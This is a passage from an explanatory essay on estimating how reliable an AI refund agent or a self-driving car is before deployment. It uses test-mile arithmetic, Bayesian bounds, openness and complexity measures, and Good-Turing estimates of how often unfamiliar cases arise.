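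A fleet of 100 was larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of, but it is small now. On the same schedule, the 3,791 cars in Waymo's flooding recall would cover 275 million miles in about four months. Derek Jones made a similar objection on a mailing list for safety engineers, calling RAND's estimates of hundreds of years silly because a large fleet could cover the distance much faster. Replying in the same thread, Strigini (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) pointed out that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A large fleet's record can show that its cars have been safe, but somebody had to approve the cars before that record existed. The retailer has the same difficulty if it can collect 300,000 real emails only by letting the agent answer them.

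Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they showed that if an observer starts with no beliefs about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the observer should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

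Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

The table applies the rule of three to each of these cases.

| Failure | Tolerable rate | Clean operation needed (95% confidence) |
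|---|---|---|
| Large wrongful payout (invented) | 1 per 100,000 messages | 300,000 messages |
| Reported car crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft system | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Simulation makes long tests easier to run. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish, and that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. But the test set-up may still be flawed. The retailer could probably generate 300,000 artificial emails, but if they were variations on 1,000 templates, they might provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials. It would also need a reliable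 way to recognise wrongful payouts. If the checker missed half of them, 300,000 messages with no detected failures would provide only as much evidence as 150,000 properly checked ones.

### Starting with some confidence

The rule of three uses only the test record, but developers usually have other reasons to expect a system to work. Bayesian methods combine those reasons with the test results. They normally need a complete *prior*, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify in such detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a few beliefs from the assessor, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer.

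Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used the method to reply to the RAND study. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Let *p* be the less ambitious rate that the assessor wants to demonstrate. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

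θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The formula assumes that the system either just meets the goal or is slightly worse than *p*. This is the least favourable case, because an unacceptable system is hardest to detect by testing when it is only slightly worse than *p*.

For cars, the goal was to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim was that they are at least as safe. An assessor who began 90% confident that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who began only 10% confident would need 476 million. With the same formula and a goal of 1 in 10 million, the refund agent would need about 75,000 clean messages if the retailer began 90% confident that it met the goal, and about 520,000 if the retailer began 10% confident.

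Zhao and colleagues suggest basing a starting point such as 90% on the record of similar systems, simulation, and simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives an idea of how much experience this takes. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an observer who started with no opinion of it should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% requires eight successes out of eight, and the new project has to resemble the old ones. The retailer would also have to know that each of the eight earlier agents met a goal of 1 in 10 million, which is harder to establish than the claim it is trying to prove.

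The method meets the objection that the rule of three discards useful knowledge, but I expect few developers of language-model agents could justify a 90% prior for such a demanding goal.

### Why a different environment voids the bound

These calculations all assume that the trials come from the environment where the system will work. On the same mailing list in 2016, an engineer calculated from RAND's graph that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that this holds only if the cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers did.

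This is because *p* depends on the mixture of cases, as it did for the classifier of cats and dogs, so a clean record on form requests only puts a bound on the failure rate for form requests. Suppose, as before, that 10% of emails are of kinds the form never produced. Even if the agent never made a large wrongful payout on the other 90%, its failure rate on the unfamiliar emails would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to meet the overall target. To support that claim, testers would need about 30,000 emails of the unfamiliar kinds, in realistic proportions, all handled without such a payout, and the form cannot supply these emails.

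Evidence from an old environment can count toward a new one if the assessor has good reason to think the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further testing is necessary. At 99% confidence, the car needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs another 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor's strong prior confidence was about the first city and only the weaker belief that the second is no more dangerous extends it there. The retailer is in a worse position because it has good reason to think that an inbox open to strangers is harder than a form behind a login page.

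Changes to the system cause the same problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so a retailer that switches to a new model halfway through its 300,000 messages can't simply add the two halves together.

The assumption that trials are independent is another weak point. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) worked through an example in which the assessor has some doubt about independence. Worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, but eventually falls, because a very long clean run might only reflect a long spell of easy conditions. The same could be true of a spring without failures in the inbox, if the difficult emails arrive after Christmas or when someone shares a trick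 online.

### What a payout cap changes

Instead of proving that failures are extremely rare, the retailer can make them cheaper. Suppose the payment software refuses to let the agent pay more than $500 on any message and passes larger refunds to a member of staff. A large wrongful payout now costs at most $500, so the same five cents per message allows

$0.05 / $500 = 1 in 10,000

The retailer then needs about 30,000 clean messages, which is three months of email instead of 30 months. The cap doesn't change how often the agent is wrong.

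The cap also works in an environment nobody has tested. If the agent wrongly paid the maximum on all 1,000 unfamiliar emails in a month, the retailer would lose $500,000. That is far too much, but without a cap the loss would have no limit. The cap is also much easier to verify than the agent, provided it is a simple check in the payment software. An instruction in the agent's prompt would not be enough, because the agent might misread it or someone might talk the agent out of following it.

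Staff have to spend time deciding every refund above the $500 cap. A lower cap would reduce the possible loss further but send them more cases, and a faulty batch of expensive lamps could overwhelm them. A limit per message does little against a customer who sends 100 messages, so the payment software should also limit the total that each account can receive.

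## Measuring the size and variety of an environment

A payout cap limits the cost of each mistake, but the retailer still has to forecast how many mistakes the agent will make. If mistakes reliably increased with the size and variety of the environment, as seems natural to expect, the retailer could calculate one number for the form and another for the inbox, and treat the gap between them as a warning. Researchers have proposed several such numbers, mostly for benchmarks and games, where counting is easy.

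### The openness score

An image classifier that has learned only cats and dogs will label a horse as one or the other. *Open-set recognition* is the study of classifiers that should label the horse "unknown" instead. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, formalised the problem, and later researchers credit them with a score for how open a test is:

openness score = 1 − √(2 × *N*_train / (*N*_test + *N*_target))

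Here *N*_train is the number of classes in the training data, *N*_target is the number the classifier has to recognise, and *N*_test is the number in the test, including unknown classes. If there are no unknown classes, all three numbers are equal and the score is 0. The score is narrower than openness in general, because it depends only on the number of classes.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on 15 classes of pictures and tested them on those 15 plus 15 unknown ones. That makes *N*_test 30, so the score is

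1 − √(30 / 45) = 18%

With 85 unknown classes, *N*_test is 100, and the score rises to

1 − √(30 / 115) = 49%

Over this range, a plain classifier's accuracy fell rapidly, while the team's method, which learns a separate model of each known class, lost little accuracy.

*Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (Schlachter, Liao and Yang, 2019) found no such decline. Three methods were trained on six classes, and the number of unknown classes was raised from 20 to 200, which increased the openness score from 39% to 76%. The best method got 69.5% with 20 unknown classes and 70.1% with 200. The weakest stayed at about 52%, but this is little evidence of robustness, since a classifier that rejected every picture would get 50%.

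The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the teams measured success differently. Huang and colleagues used plain accuracy, which counts every picture equally. Schlachter and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on known classes and the accuracy on unknown ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of known pictures and 50% of unknown ones, and every class has the same number of pictures. With 15 known and 15 unknown classes, its plain accuracy is 65%. With 15 known and 85 unknown classes, its plain accuracy falls to 54.5%, only because more of the pictures are unknown. Its balanced accuracy is 65% in both tests. Some of the decline that Huang and colleagues observed could have this cause, but we can't tell how much because they report only overall accuracy for that experiment.

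The score does worse in a comparison across datasets. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) tested one method on six combinations of known and unknown classes. They measured how well it separated known from unknown with AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random picture from a known class as more familiar than a random picture from an unknown class. Guessing would give 50%.

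| Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 handwritten digits | 4 other digits | 13% | 99.1% |
| 6 digits from house numbers | 4 other digits | 13% | 94.1% |
| 6 kinds of animal or vehicle | 4 other kinds | 13% | 80.1% |
| 4 kinds of vehicle | 10 kinds of animal | 33% | 87.7% |
| 4 kinds of vehicle | 50 kinds of animal | 63% | 87.0% |
| 20 kinds of animal or object | 180 other kinds | 57% | 76.0% |

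The top three rows have the same openness score but very different results. The two vehicle rows have very different scores but almost the same result, even though one has five times as many unknown classes. This is probably because a truck does not look much like any animal, so another forty animals add little difficulty. In the third row, the classifier might know cats and then encounter dogs, which look more like each other than trucks and animals do. Miller and colleagues note that difficulty depends on visual similarity as well as the openness score.

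The openness score does seem to indicate trouble for classifiers that have no good way to reject unfamiliar cases. Dhifli and Diallo (2015), in *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, withheld more and more classes from the training data for two tasks, reading digits and recognising faces. An ordinary classifier got steadily worse, because it had to label every unknown face as one of the people in its training data. Methods that could reject a face did better, although the openness score is the same for both kinds of method. One still had an F-score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, of almost 95% when trained on only 8 of the 40 people in the test.

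### Counting classes that nobody has seen

In all these experiments, the researchers knew how many unknown classes there were because they had hidden them. The retailer has no such count. Its form offered four reasons for a refund. If the emails turn out to contain eight more, *N*_test is 12 and the score is

1 − √(8 / 16) = 29%

But a colleague might sort the same emails into two broad new reasons instead of eight narrow ones. *N*_test would then be 6 and the score 11%, even though the inbox hasn't changed. The score is also the same whether the new reasons account for half of all emails or one in a thousand, although that share greatly affects the number of errors.

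Dhifli and Diallo point out that the number of classes a classifier could encounter is, at least in theory, undefined. If customers can keep inventing new kinds of request, *N*_test has no upper limit and every real inbox would score close to 100%, so the score could not rank inboxes.

Researchers do not even agree on the formula for openness. Dhifli and Diallo use the share of classes that are unknown, which would give 50% and 85% for the two tests scored above at 18% and 49%. Schlachter and colleagues use a third formula, which would give 29% and 61%. An assessor who reads that a system copes with "50% openness" has to find out which formula the developer used.

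### Size, sparsity and diversity

The domain-complexity measures of Doctor and colleagues do not require a count of unknown classes. They separate *intrinsic* complexity, which exists regardless of the system, from *extrinsic* complexity, which depends on the system's goals, plans, sensors and skills. For the refund agent, the number of products the retailer sells is intrinsic, while any difficulty the agent has in reading photographs is extrinsic. The measures fall into three kinds.

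*Dimensionality* is the size of the space of possibilities. For a board game, this can be the number of possible positions, usually given as a logarithm to base 10 because the numbers are large. Each of the nine squares in tic-tac-toe is empty, X or O, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements, and the logarithm is 4.3. For Qubic, a version on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid, the maximum is 3^64 and the logarithm is about 30. For Monopoly, the logarithm is about 80 when the calculation includes money, ownership and mortgages.

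*Sparsity* is how thinly the useful information, or the successful strategies, are spread. One measure of it is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Sort *N* quantities from smallest to largest, and let *s*_k be the share of the total that belongs to the *k*th. Then

Gini index = 1 − 2 × sum of *s*_k × (*N* − *k* + ½) / *N*

This is 0 if all the shares are equal, and close to 1 if one of many quantities has nearly everything.

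*Diversity* is how hard the environment is to summarise. The main measure is normalised entropy. If *p*_i is the share of cases that are of kind *i*, and there are *N* kinds,

normalised entropy = −(sum of *p*_i × log₂ *p*_i) / log₂ *N*

This is 0 if every case is of the same kind and 1 if all the kinds are equally common.

The invented refund agent provides a small case to try, with the same mixtures of returns and damage claims as before. For the form, which had 90% returns, the Gini index is

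1 − 2 × (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.4

and the normalised entropy is 0.47. The table adds the emails, and a third mixture with the form's proportions reversed. The error rates come from reweighting the agent's form results, as before.

| Mixture | Gini index | Normalised entropy | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form: 90% returns, 10% damage claims | 0.4 | 0.47 | 1.0% |
| Emails: 60% returns, 40% damage claims | 0.1 | 0.97 | 2.3% |
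| Reversed: 10% returns, 90% damage claims | 0.4 | 0.47 | 4.6% |

The form and the reversed mixture are equally sparse and equally diverse, but the agent would make more than four times as many errors on the reversed mixture. Neither measure depends on which kind of request is common, though that matters most for this agent.

Entropy is also hard to interpret. Doctor and colleagues say that diversity is highest when normalised entropy is near 0.5, which would make the form more diverse than the inbox. They therefore take a value of 0.93 for a set of photographs as a sign of low diversity, but for Monopoly they take values close to 1 as a sign of high complexity. An assessor who uses entropy should decide in advance what a high value means.

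### The underwater vehicle

Their main example of a real failure is an underwater vehicle from a 2014 paper by Wilson, McMahon and Aha. The developers had built its planning software in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant that the vehicle's situation had changed. In the sea, the readings are noisy, and many different readings can correspond to the same situation. The software treated each fluctuation as a conflict between the world and its model, so it kept making new plans. A vehicle that keeps replanning like this can freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its operators. The developers solved the problem by grouping the readings into ranges, so that small differences no longer triggered a new plan, and the vehicle then worked in open water.

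Doctor and colleagues reasonably describe the move from simulator to sea as an increase in dimensionality and diversity, but they do so in hindsight and don't calculate either measure for the simulator or the sea. The numbers probably wouldn't have led anyone to the fault, because the sea differs from a simulator in countless ways, some of them irrelevant to the fault. The difference that stopped the vehicle was that a new reading no longer implied a new situation. Once the developers had dealt with that, the vehicle could operate at sea, even though the sea was no less varied than before.

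The refund agent could fail in much the same way. Every submission through the form was a separate request, but a customer who gets no reply to an email may write again in different words and from another address. An agent that treats each message as a new request might then pay the refund twice. The retailer is more likely to discover this problem by listing the agent's assumptions than by measuring how varied the emails are.

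### Whether the measures have predicted any failures

The paper's case studies apply the measures to settings as different as games, image collections and a table of flower measurements, but the calculation varies. In some of the games, sparsity is the share of action sequences that succeed, so a low number means that success is rare. For one set of images, it is the share of each picture that is empty background, so a high number means that information is rare. These figures cannot be compared. None of the case studies tests whether the measures can predict how often a system will fail.

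The closest thing to a test uses CartPole, the pole-balancing problem. The researchers increased gravity from 9.8 m/s² to 250 m/s², a change that had roughly halved a learning agent's average performance in earlier experiments. The estimated share of action sequences that succeed barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.112, and the total entropy of the observations fell from 20.6 to 17.6 bits. Someone with only these numbers would have expected the high-gravity version to be about as hard as the original, and perhaps slightly easier.

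The same measures did change for a three-dimensional version of the game, in which balls also move around the cart. The share of successful sequences dropped to 0.054 and the entropy rose to 100 bits. So the measures seem to detect additional moving parts much better than a change in how the existing parts behave. This is a serious limitation, because a change in behaviour can easily make a system fail. Complexity measures also do not show how much a particular novelty lowers performance.

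Doctor and colleagues leave to future research whether tasks in a more complex environment are always more difficult or only more difficult on average.

### The smallest agent that succeeds

Pereyda and Holder (2020), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, take a different approach and measure an environment by what it takes to succeed there. For each possible score on a task, there is in principle a smallest agent that can achieve it. Their measure adds up the sizes of these agents over the whole range of scores:

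complexity = ∫ (size of the smallest agent that achieves score *V*) d*V*

If a tiny agent can get full marks, the complexity is low, however many objects the environment contains.

Nobody can be sure of having found the smallest agent, so researchers have to approximate the measure. In earlier work, Pereyda and Holder searched for the smallest neural network that reached 95% of the maximum score, but the result depended on how good the search was. In 2020 they instead trained many networks of random sizes, each for the same amount. They fitted a straight line to the relationship between size and score, and used the area under the line as the approximation.

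They did this for five datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, two collections of photographs (one with 10 classes and one with 100), and a version of CartPole in which the network learns to copy a trained agent's moves. The photographs with 100 classes had the highest measured complexity and CartPole had the lowest. The values agreed, within the margin of error, with an estimate based on the entropy of the pictures and their labels.

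The ranking is plausible, but the check is weak because the entropy estimate is another measure of complexity. Agreement between the two is not evidence that either one predicts failure. The estimate also appears to contain an error. The paper adds 3.32 bits per picture for the labels of the 100-class collection, which is the correct figure for ten classes. For 100 classes it should be 6.64.

A simpler version of the idea did respond to gravity. Doctor and colleagues trained CartPole agents under one value of gravity, tested them under another, and recorded how many layers a network needed to reach a given score. Agents needed more layers when gravity increased, and the effect was smaller when gravity decreased. This makes sense because the method measures how well agents perform in the changed environment, while the entropy of the observations can stay much the same even when balancing becomes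 harder.

That advantage is also the main drawback for the retailer. To train hundreds of networks on the inbox, it would need a large collection of emails with correct decisions, and with such a collection it could simply test the refund agent directly. A variant that needs less data would be to run a small, a medium and a large language model on a few hundred form requests and a few hundred sample emails. If the small model handles the form well and only the large one handles the emails well, the inbox is more demanding, and an agent built on the medium model would probably handle the emails poorly. A more detailed version would forecast success on individual tasks from their descriptions.

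### Vast but easy, tiny but hard

Roboticists have rated environments for a long time. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework from NIST, describes an unmanned vehicle on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment (including terrain and weather), and how much it can do without human help. Separate axes are convenient for describing how autonomous a vehicle is, which is the framework's purpose. But a rating of the environment alone is a flawed predictor of failure, because the mission determines how much of the environment matters.

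Doctor and colleagues give an extreme example. An agent wakes up in a forest with a million trees and a thousand other objects, which it could combine into a hundred different tools. The number of possible arrangements is astronomical, but the agent only has to chop down one tree, so it can walk to the nearest one and start chopping. Adding something to an environment can even make a task easier. A boulder in a maze is a new kind of object, but if it blocks a wrong turn, the agent has fewer ways to get lost.

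Small environments can also be hard. CartPole has a cart, a pole and two possible actions, but the learning agent lost about half its performance under high gravity.

One response is to measure only the part of the environment that matters for the task, which the framework treats as a separate category called the *task solution space*. This helps in some cases, such as the car that only has to move forward one metre. But it doesn't help in the forest, where every tree and every tool is part of some valid solution, so the task solution space is also huge. The forest task is easy because one of its solutions is very simple.

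Sparsity can mislead in the opposite direction. In a simplified task from a Minecraft-like game, an agent has to take 12 steps to a tree and then break off some wood. It has 43 possible actions at each of the 13 moves, and only 792 sequences succeed, so the share of successful sequences is

792 / 43^13 ≈ 4.6 × 10^−19

An agent acting at random would almost never get the wood, but the task is trivial for an agent that can see the tree and knows how to walk. Sparsity measured this way describes how hard the task is for an agent that knows nothing, and nobody is considering deploying one.

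The objection therefore seems to rule out using size or variety to compare different tasks. It is weaker when the task and the system stay the same and only the environment changes, as when a retailer compares two inboxes for one agent. Some evidence supports this narrower use. Doctor and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Remus and Ziegelmayer, who measured properties of texts such as the rarity and richness of their words, and found that complexity correlated strongly with the performance of a standard classifier. The retailer could calculate the same properties for its form requests and a sample of emails in an afternoon. But a classifier from 2014 may struggle with rare words that a current language model reads easily, so the retailer would need to check the correlation again for the refund agent.

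Size is more dependable as a guide to how much of an environment testing can cover. A tester can check a tic-tac-toe program in each of the game's roughly 6,000 possible positions, but nobody could do that for Qubic. In the earlier example, ten attributes with four values each gave the retailer 1,048,576 combinations. If its refund policy depends on only three of those attributes, there are just

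4^3 = 64

combinations that should affect the decision, and 1,000 requests could cover each of them about 15 times.

This smaller figure is valid only if the other seven attributes have no effect on the agent. A customer's tone may be irrelevant under the policy, but a language model reads the whole email, and an angry or pitiful tone might sway it. The retailer can check this fairly easily by taking requests that the agent decided correctly, rewriting them in a different tone or language without changing the facts, and seeing whether the decisions stay the same.

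## Estimating how often unfamiliar situations will arise

The openness score requires a count of unknown classes, which the retailer does not have. To forecast errors, the retailer needs only the share of emails that will belong to those classes, which it can estimate from a sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimation method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species.

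### The Good-Turing estimate

In the invented example, suppose staff answer 1,000 emails themselves before the agent takes over, and sort them into types such as "damaged item, photograph attached, one order". They find 160 types, of which 40 occur exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

chance that the next email is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / sample size = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

At 10,000 emails a month, that is about 400 emails of types missing from the sample. Statisticians call this 4% the *missing mass*.

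Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive the estimate by leaving out one observation at a time. If the type of the email left out doesn't appear among the other 999, that email would have been new to someone who had read only the others. This is true of exactly 40 of the 1,000 emails, the ones whose type occurs once. A sample of 999 is almost the same as a sample of 1,000, so the chance that the next email is of a new type should also be about 4%.

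The estimate works for any number of types and any pattern of frequencies, provided the emails are independent draws from the same source. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error is at most about 0.617/*n* for a sample of size *n*, even in the worst case. For 1,000 emails, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. The error is usually smaller when few types occur once, and a common approximation to the standard error is

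√(types seen once + 2 × types seen twice) / sample size

If 15 types occur twice, this is √70 / 1,000, or about 0.8 percentage points. The retailer can therefore expect between 240 and 560 emails of new types a month.

An error of one or two percentage points is tolerable when the estimate is 4%, but not when the true rate is tiny. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small error relative to the missing mass without some assumption about the distribution. A type that makes up 1 in 1,000 emails has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. If no type occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but new types could still arrive.

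The estimate narrows the earlier forecast, in which 10% of emails were of untested types and the error rate could be from 2.1% to 12.1%. If the retailer tests the agent on every type in the sample, the untested share falls to about 4%. If the error rate on tested types is still 2.3%, the overall rate must be between 2.2% and 6.2%, depending on how many of the unfamiliar emails the agent gets wrong.

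A single example of a type is thin evidence, though. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that a sample contains too rarely to support a claim of reliability. The same leave-one-out argument gives

share of future emails whose type occurs *r* times in the sample ≈ (*r* + 1) × (types seen *r* + 1 times) / sample size

With 15 types seen twice and, say, 9 seen three times, 3% of future emails will be of types with one example and 2.7% of types with two. Another 4% will be of types with none, so nearly 10% of emails will be of types for which the retailer has fewer than three examples.

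*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the method to AI agents. It sorts the failures in a set of agent records into 538 categories and estimates the chance of a failure from a category not yet observed. Upper limits based on Good-Turing were safe but loose. A new method gave tighter limits that stay valid however often the tester checks them. The cases came from a known distribution, so both sets of limits could be checked against the true probability. The retailer won't know the distribution of its emails, so the result supports the arithmetic but not the assumption that next month's emails will resemble the sample.

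### Extending the estimate to larger samples

A *discovery curve* plots the number of types found against the number of cases examined. It rises steeply at first, then flattens as most cases turn out to be familiar. Its slope at any point is the chance that the next case is a new type. *STADS* (2018), which applies these ideas to software testing, takes the reciprocal of the slope to get the expected number of cases until the next new type. For the inbox, this is 1 / 0.04, or 25 emails.

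Because the slope keeps falling, the 400 emails a month will contain fewer than 400 new types, and some types will arrive several times. The retailer may also want to know the number of types, since staff have to write a rule for each.

The classic version of this problem concerns butterflies. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story of the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. If the new sample is *t* times the size of the old one,

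new types ≈ *t* × (types seen once) − *t*² × (types seen twice) + *t*³ × (types seen three times) − …

For Corbet, *t* was 1, and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − … came to 75 new species.

The formula works well up to *t* = 1, which doubles the sample. Beyond that, the powers of *t* magnify random errors in the counts. The retailer wants to extrapolate from 1,000 emails to another 10,000, so *t* is 10. The first three terms are then 400, −1,500 and 9,000, and their sum is useless as an estimate.

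Orlitsky and colleagues showed that smoothed versions of the formula can forecast further, up to a multiple of the sample that grows with the logarithm of its size. They also proved that no method can forecast much further than this for every possible distribution. For a sample of 1,000, the natural logarithm is about 7, so a forecast for ten times the sample is at best near the limit, though the theorem fixes that limit only up to a constant factor.

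To go further, the retailer has to assume something about the shape of the curve. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier researchers in assuming a power law, in which the number of types found grows like the sample size raised to some power α between 0 and 1. A simple estimate of α is the share of observed types that occur once, here 40/160 = 0.25. Then

new types ≈ (types so far) × ((1 + *t*)^α − 1) = 160 × (11^0.25 − 1) ≈ 131

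Eriksson found that this simple estimate of α did better in practice than a recent, more sophisticated one. But if the power law fails somewhere beyond the first 1,000 emails, the sample can't show it. It would be safer for the retailer to forecast the next 1,000 emails and check that forecast before extending it.

### When there are very many rare surprises

Two environments can produce surprises equally often and still respond very differently to testing. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk on vehicle safety, imagined cars that encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Engineers test them for a billion miles and fix whatever goes wrong. The outcome depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

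| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found | All 100, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles per surprise after fixes | None left, with luck | 1.01 million |

When surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, engineers who fix about 1,000 separate problems make the cars only 1% safer. If they kept going, they would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises.

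The number of surprises during testing is the same in both columns, but the number of repeats differs, so a team could use repeats to recognize the heavy tail. With the light tail, almost certainly no kind of surprise occurs exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the rate of new surprises is zero. With the heavy tail, about 990 kinds occur exactly once. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives one new surprise per 1.01 million miles, which is correct. An engineering team can therefore learn from its own log whether fixing problems one at a time is likely to work.

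The same check applies to the inbox. A second inbox might also have 40 one-off types in its sample, but only four other types, all very common. Both inboxes have a novelty rate of 4% today. The power-law estimate of α is 0.25 for the first and 40/44 = 0.91 for the second. If staff go through another 10,000 emails and test the agent on every type they find, the share of emails that are still new falls to about 0.7% in the first inbox, but only to 3.2% in the second.

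Koopman's figures are illustrative, and the slide that applies them to the real world has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". A more recent Koopman essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, is more definite. It argues that the number of edge cases is practically infinite, that the world keeps producing new ones, and that companies have in effect conceded this by hiring remote assistants to help robotaxis with situations they can't handle. Under the approach in ISO 21448, engineers keep finding and fixing the events that trigger unsafe behaviour. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of these events may be too expensive for anyone.

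The argument is convincing about one-at-a-time fixes, but it depends on each fix removing exactly one kind of surprise. A general fix can remove many. If the refund agent passed every email with an unreadable attachment to staff, that one rule would cover any number of types nobody had listed. A fix can also fail to remove even one. Koopman's essay cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

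### How finely to sort the cases

All these numbers depend on somebody's decision about what counts as a type. Suppose a colleague sorts the same 1,000 emails only by the reason for the refund and gets 20 types, of which 3 occur once. The estimate is now

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

or 30 emails a month instead of 400. If the colleague instead treated any difference in wording as a new type, probably all 1,000 emails would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. The openness score had the same weakness.

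How many kinds of situation remain unseen can depend heavily on which features are used to classify them. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,104 hours of city driving and cut it into 113,767 segments, each covering one junction or stretch of road. When they classified segments only by fixed features, such as the type of road and its signs, they had found every possible class after 12,233 segments. When they added features such as traffic, pedestrians and weather, all 113,767 segments covered only 26% of about 5,000 classes.

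This 26% is the share of listed classes that the team found, so the share of future driving that would be new could be much lower than 74%. On an intermediate classification, 15 classes accounted for about three-quarters of the segments, so a car could spend nearly all its time in familiar classes even though most classes were missing. Some classes may also hardly ever occur. The team never found heavy traffic at a yield sign, because the only yield sign on its maps was on a small side road. For its forecast, the retailer needs to estimate missing mass rather than coverage of a list.

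Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used real traffic, which a drone had filmed on German motorways. A neural network grouped three-second scenes into categories. The team then calculated how many scenes a dataset would need to have a 95% chance of containing every category, including a hypothetical new one that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenes:

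| Categories | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes. By this standard, that was more than enough for 64 categories but only a third of the number needed for 128. More categories require more scenes because finer sorting creates rarer categories, which take longer to appear. The figures are approximate because the full calculation would have needed trillions of simulations. The team had also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of real traffic.

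de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, collected over 200,000 scenarios from the same recordings, sorted them into 10 categories, and found that coverage could reach 100% under certain conditions. An assessor could therefore call the same stretch of motorway fully covered or badly under-sampled, depending on the scheme.

Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable metric for choosing the number of categories. A reasonable principle is to put two cases in the same category if success on one is good evidence of success on the other, which is close to Wiesbrock's advice on splitting classes. By this principle, the category "person beside stop sign" would be too broad, as an example from Koopman's essay shows. It would include both a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The two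 look much alike, but the car should stop and then proceed in the first case, and wait until the worker turns the sign in the second.

If the agent's errors cluster in one part of a type, the type is too coarse, and the true novelty rate is probably higher than the estimate. If neighbouring types call for the same decision and the agent handles them equally well, the scheme is probably too fine. The retailer should also have two people sort the same emails independently. If one finds 40 one-off types and the other finds 12, the estimate depends mostly on who did the sorting. The retailer has to set the sorting rules before counting, because anyone hoping for a low novelty rate will be tempted to force an awkward email into an existing type.

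### When the sample no longer represents the inbox

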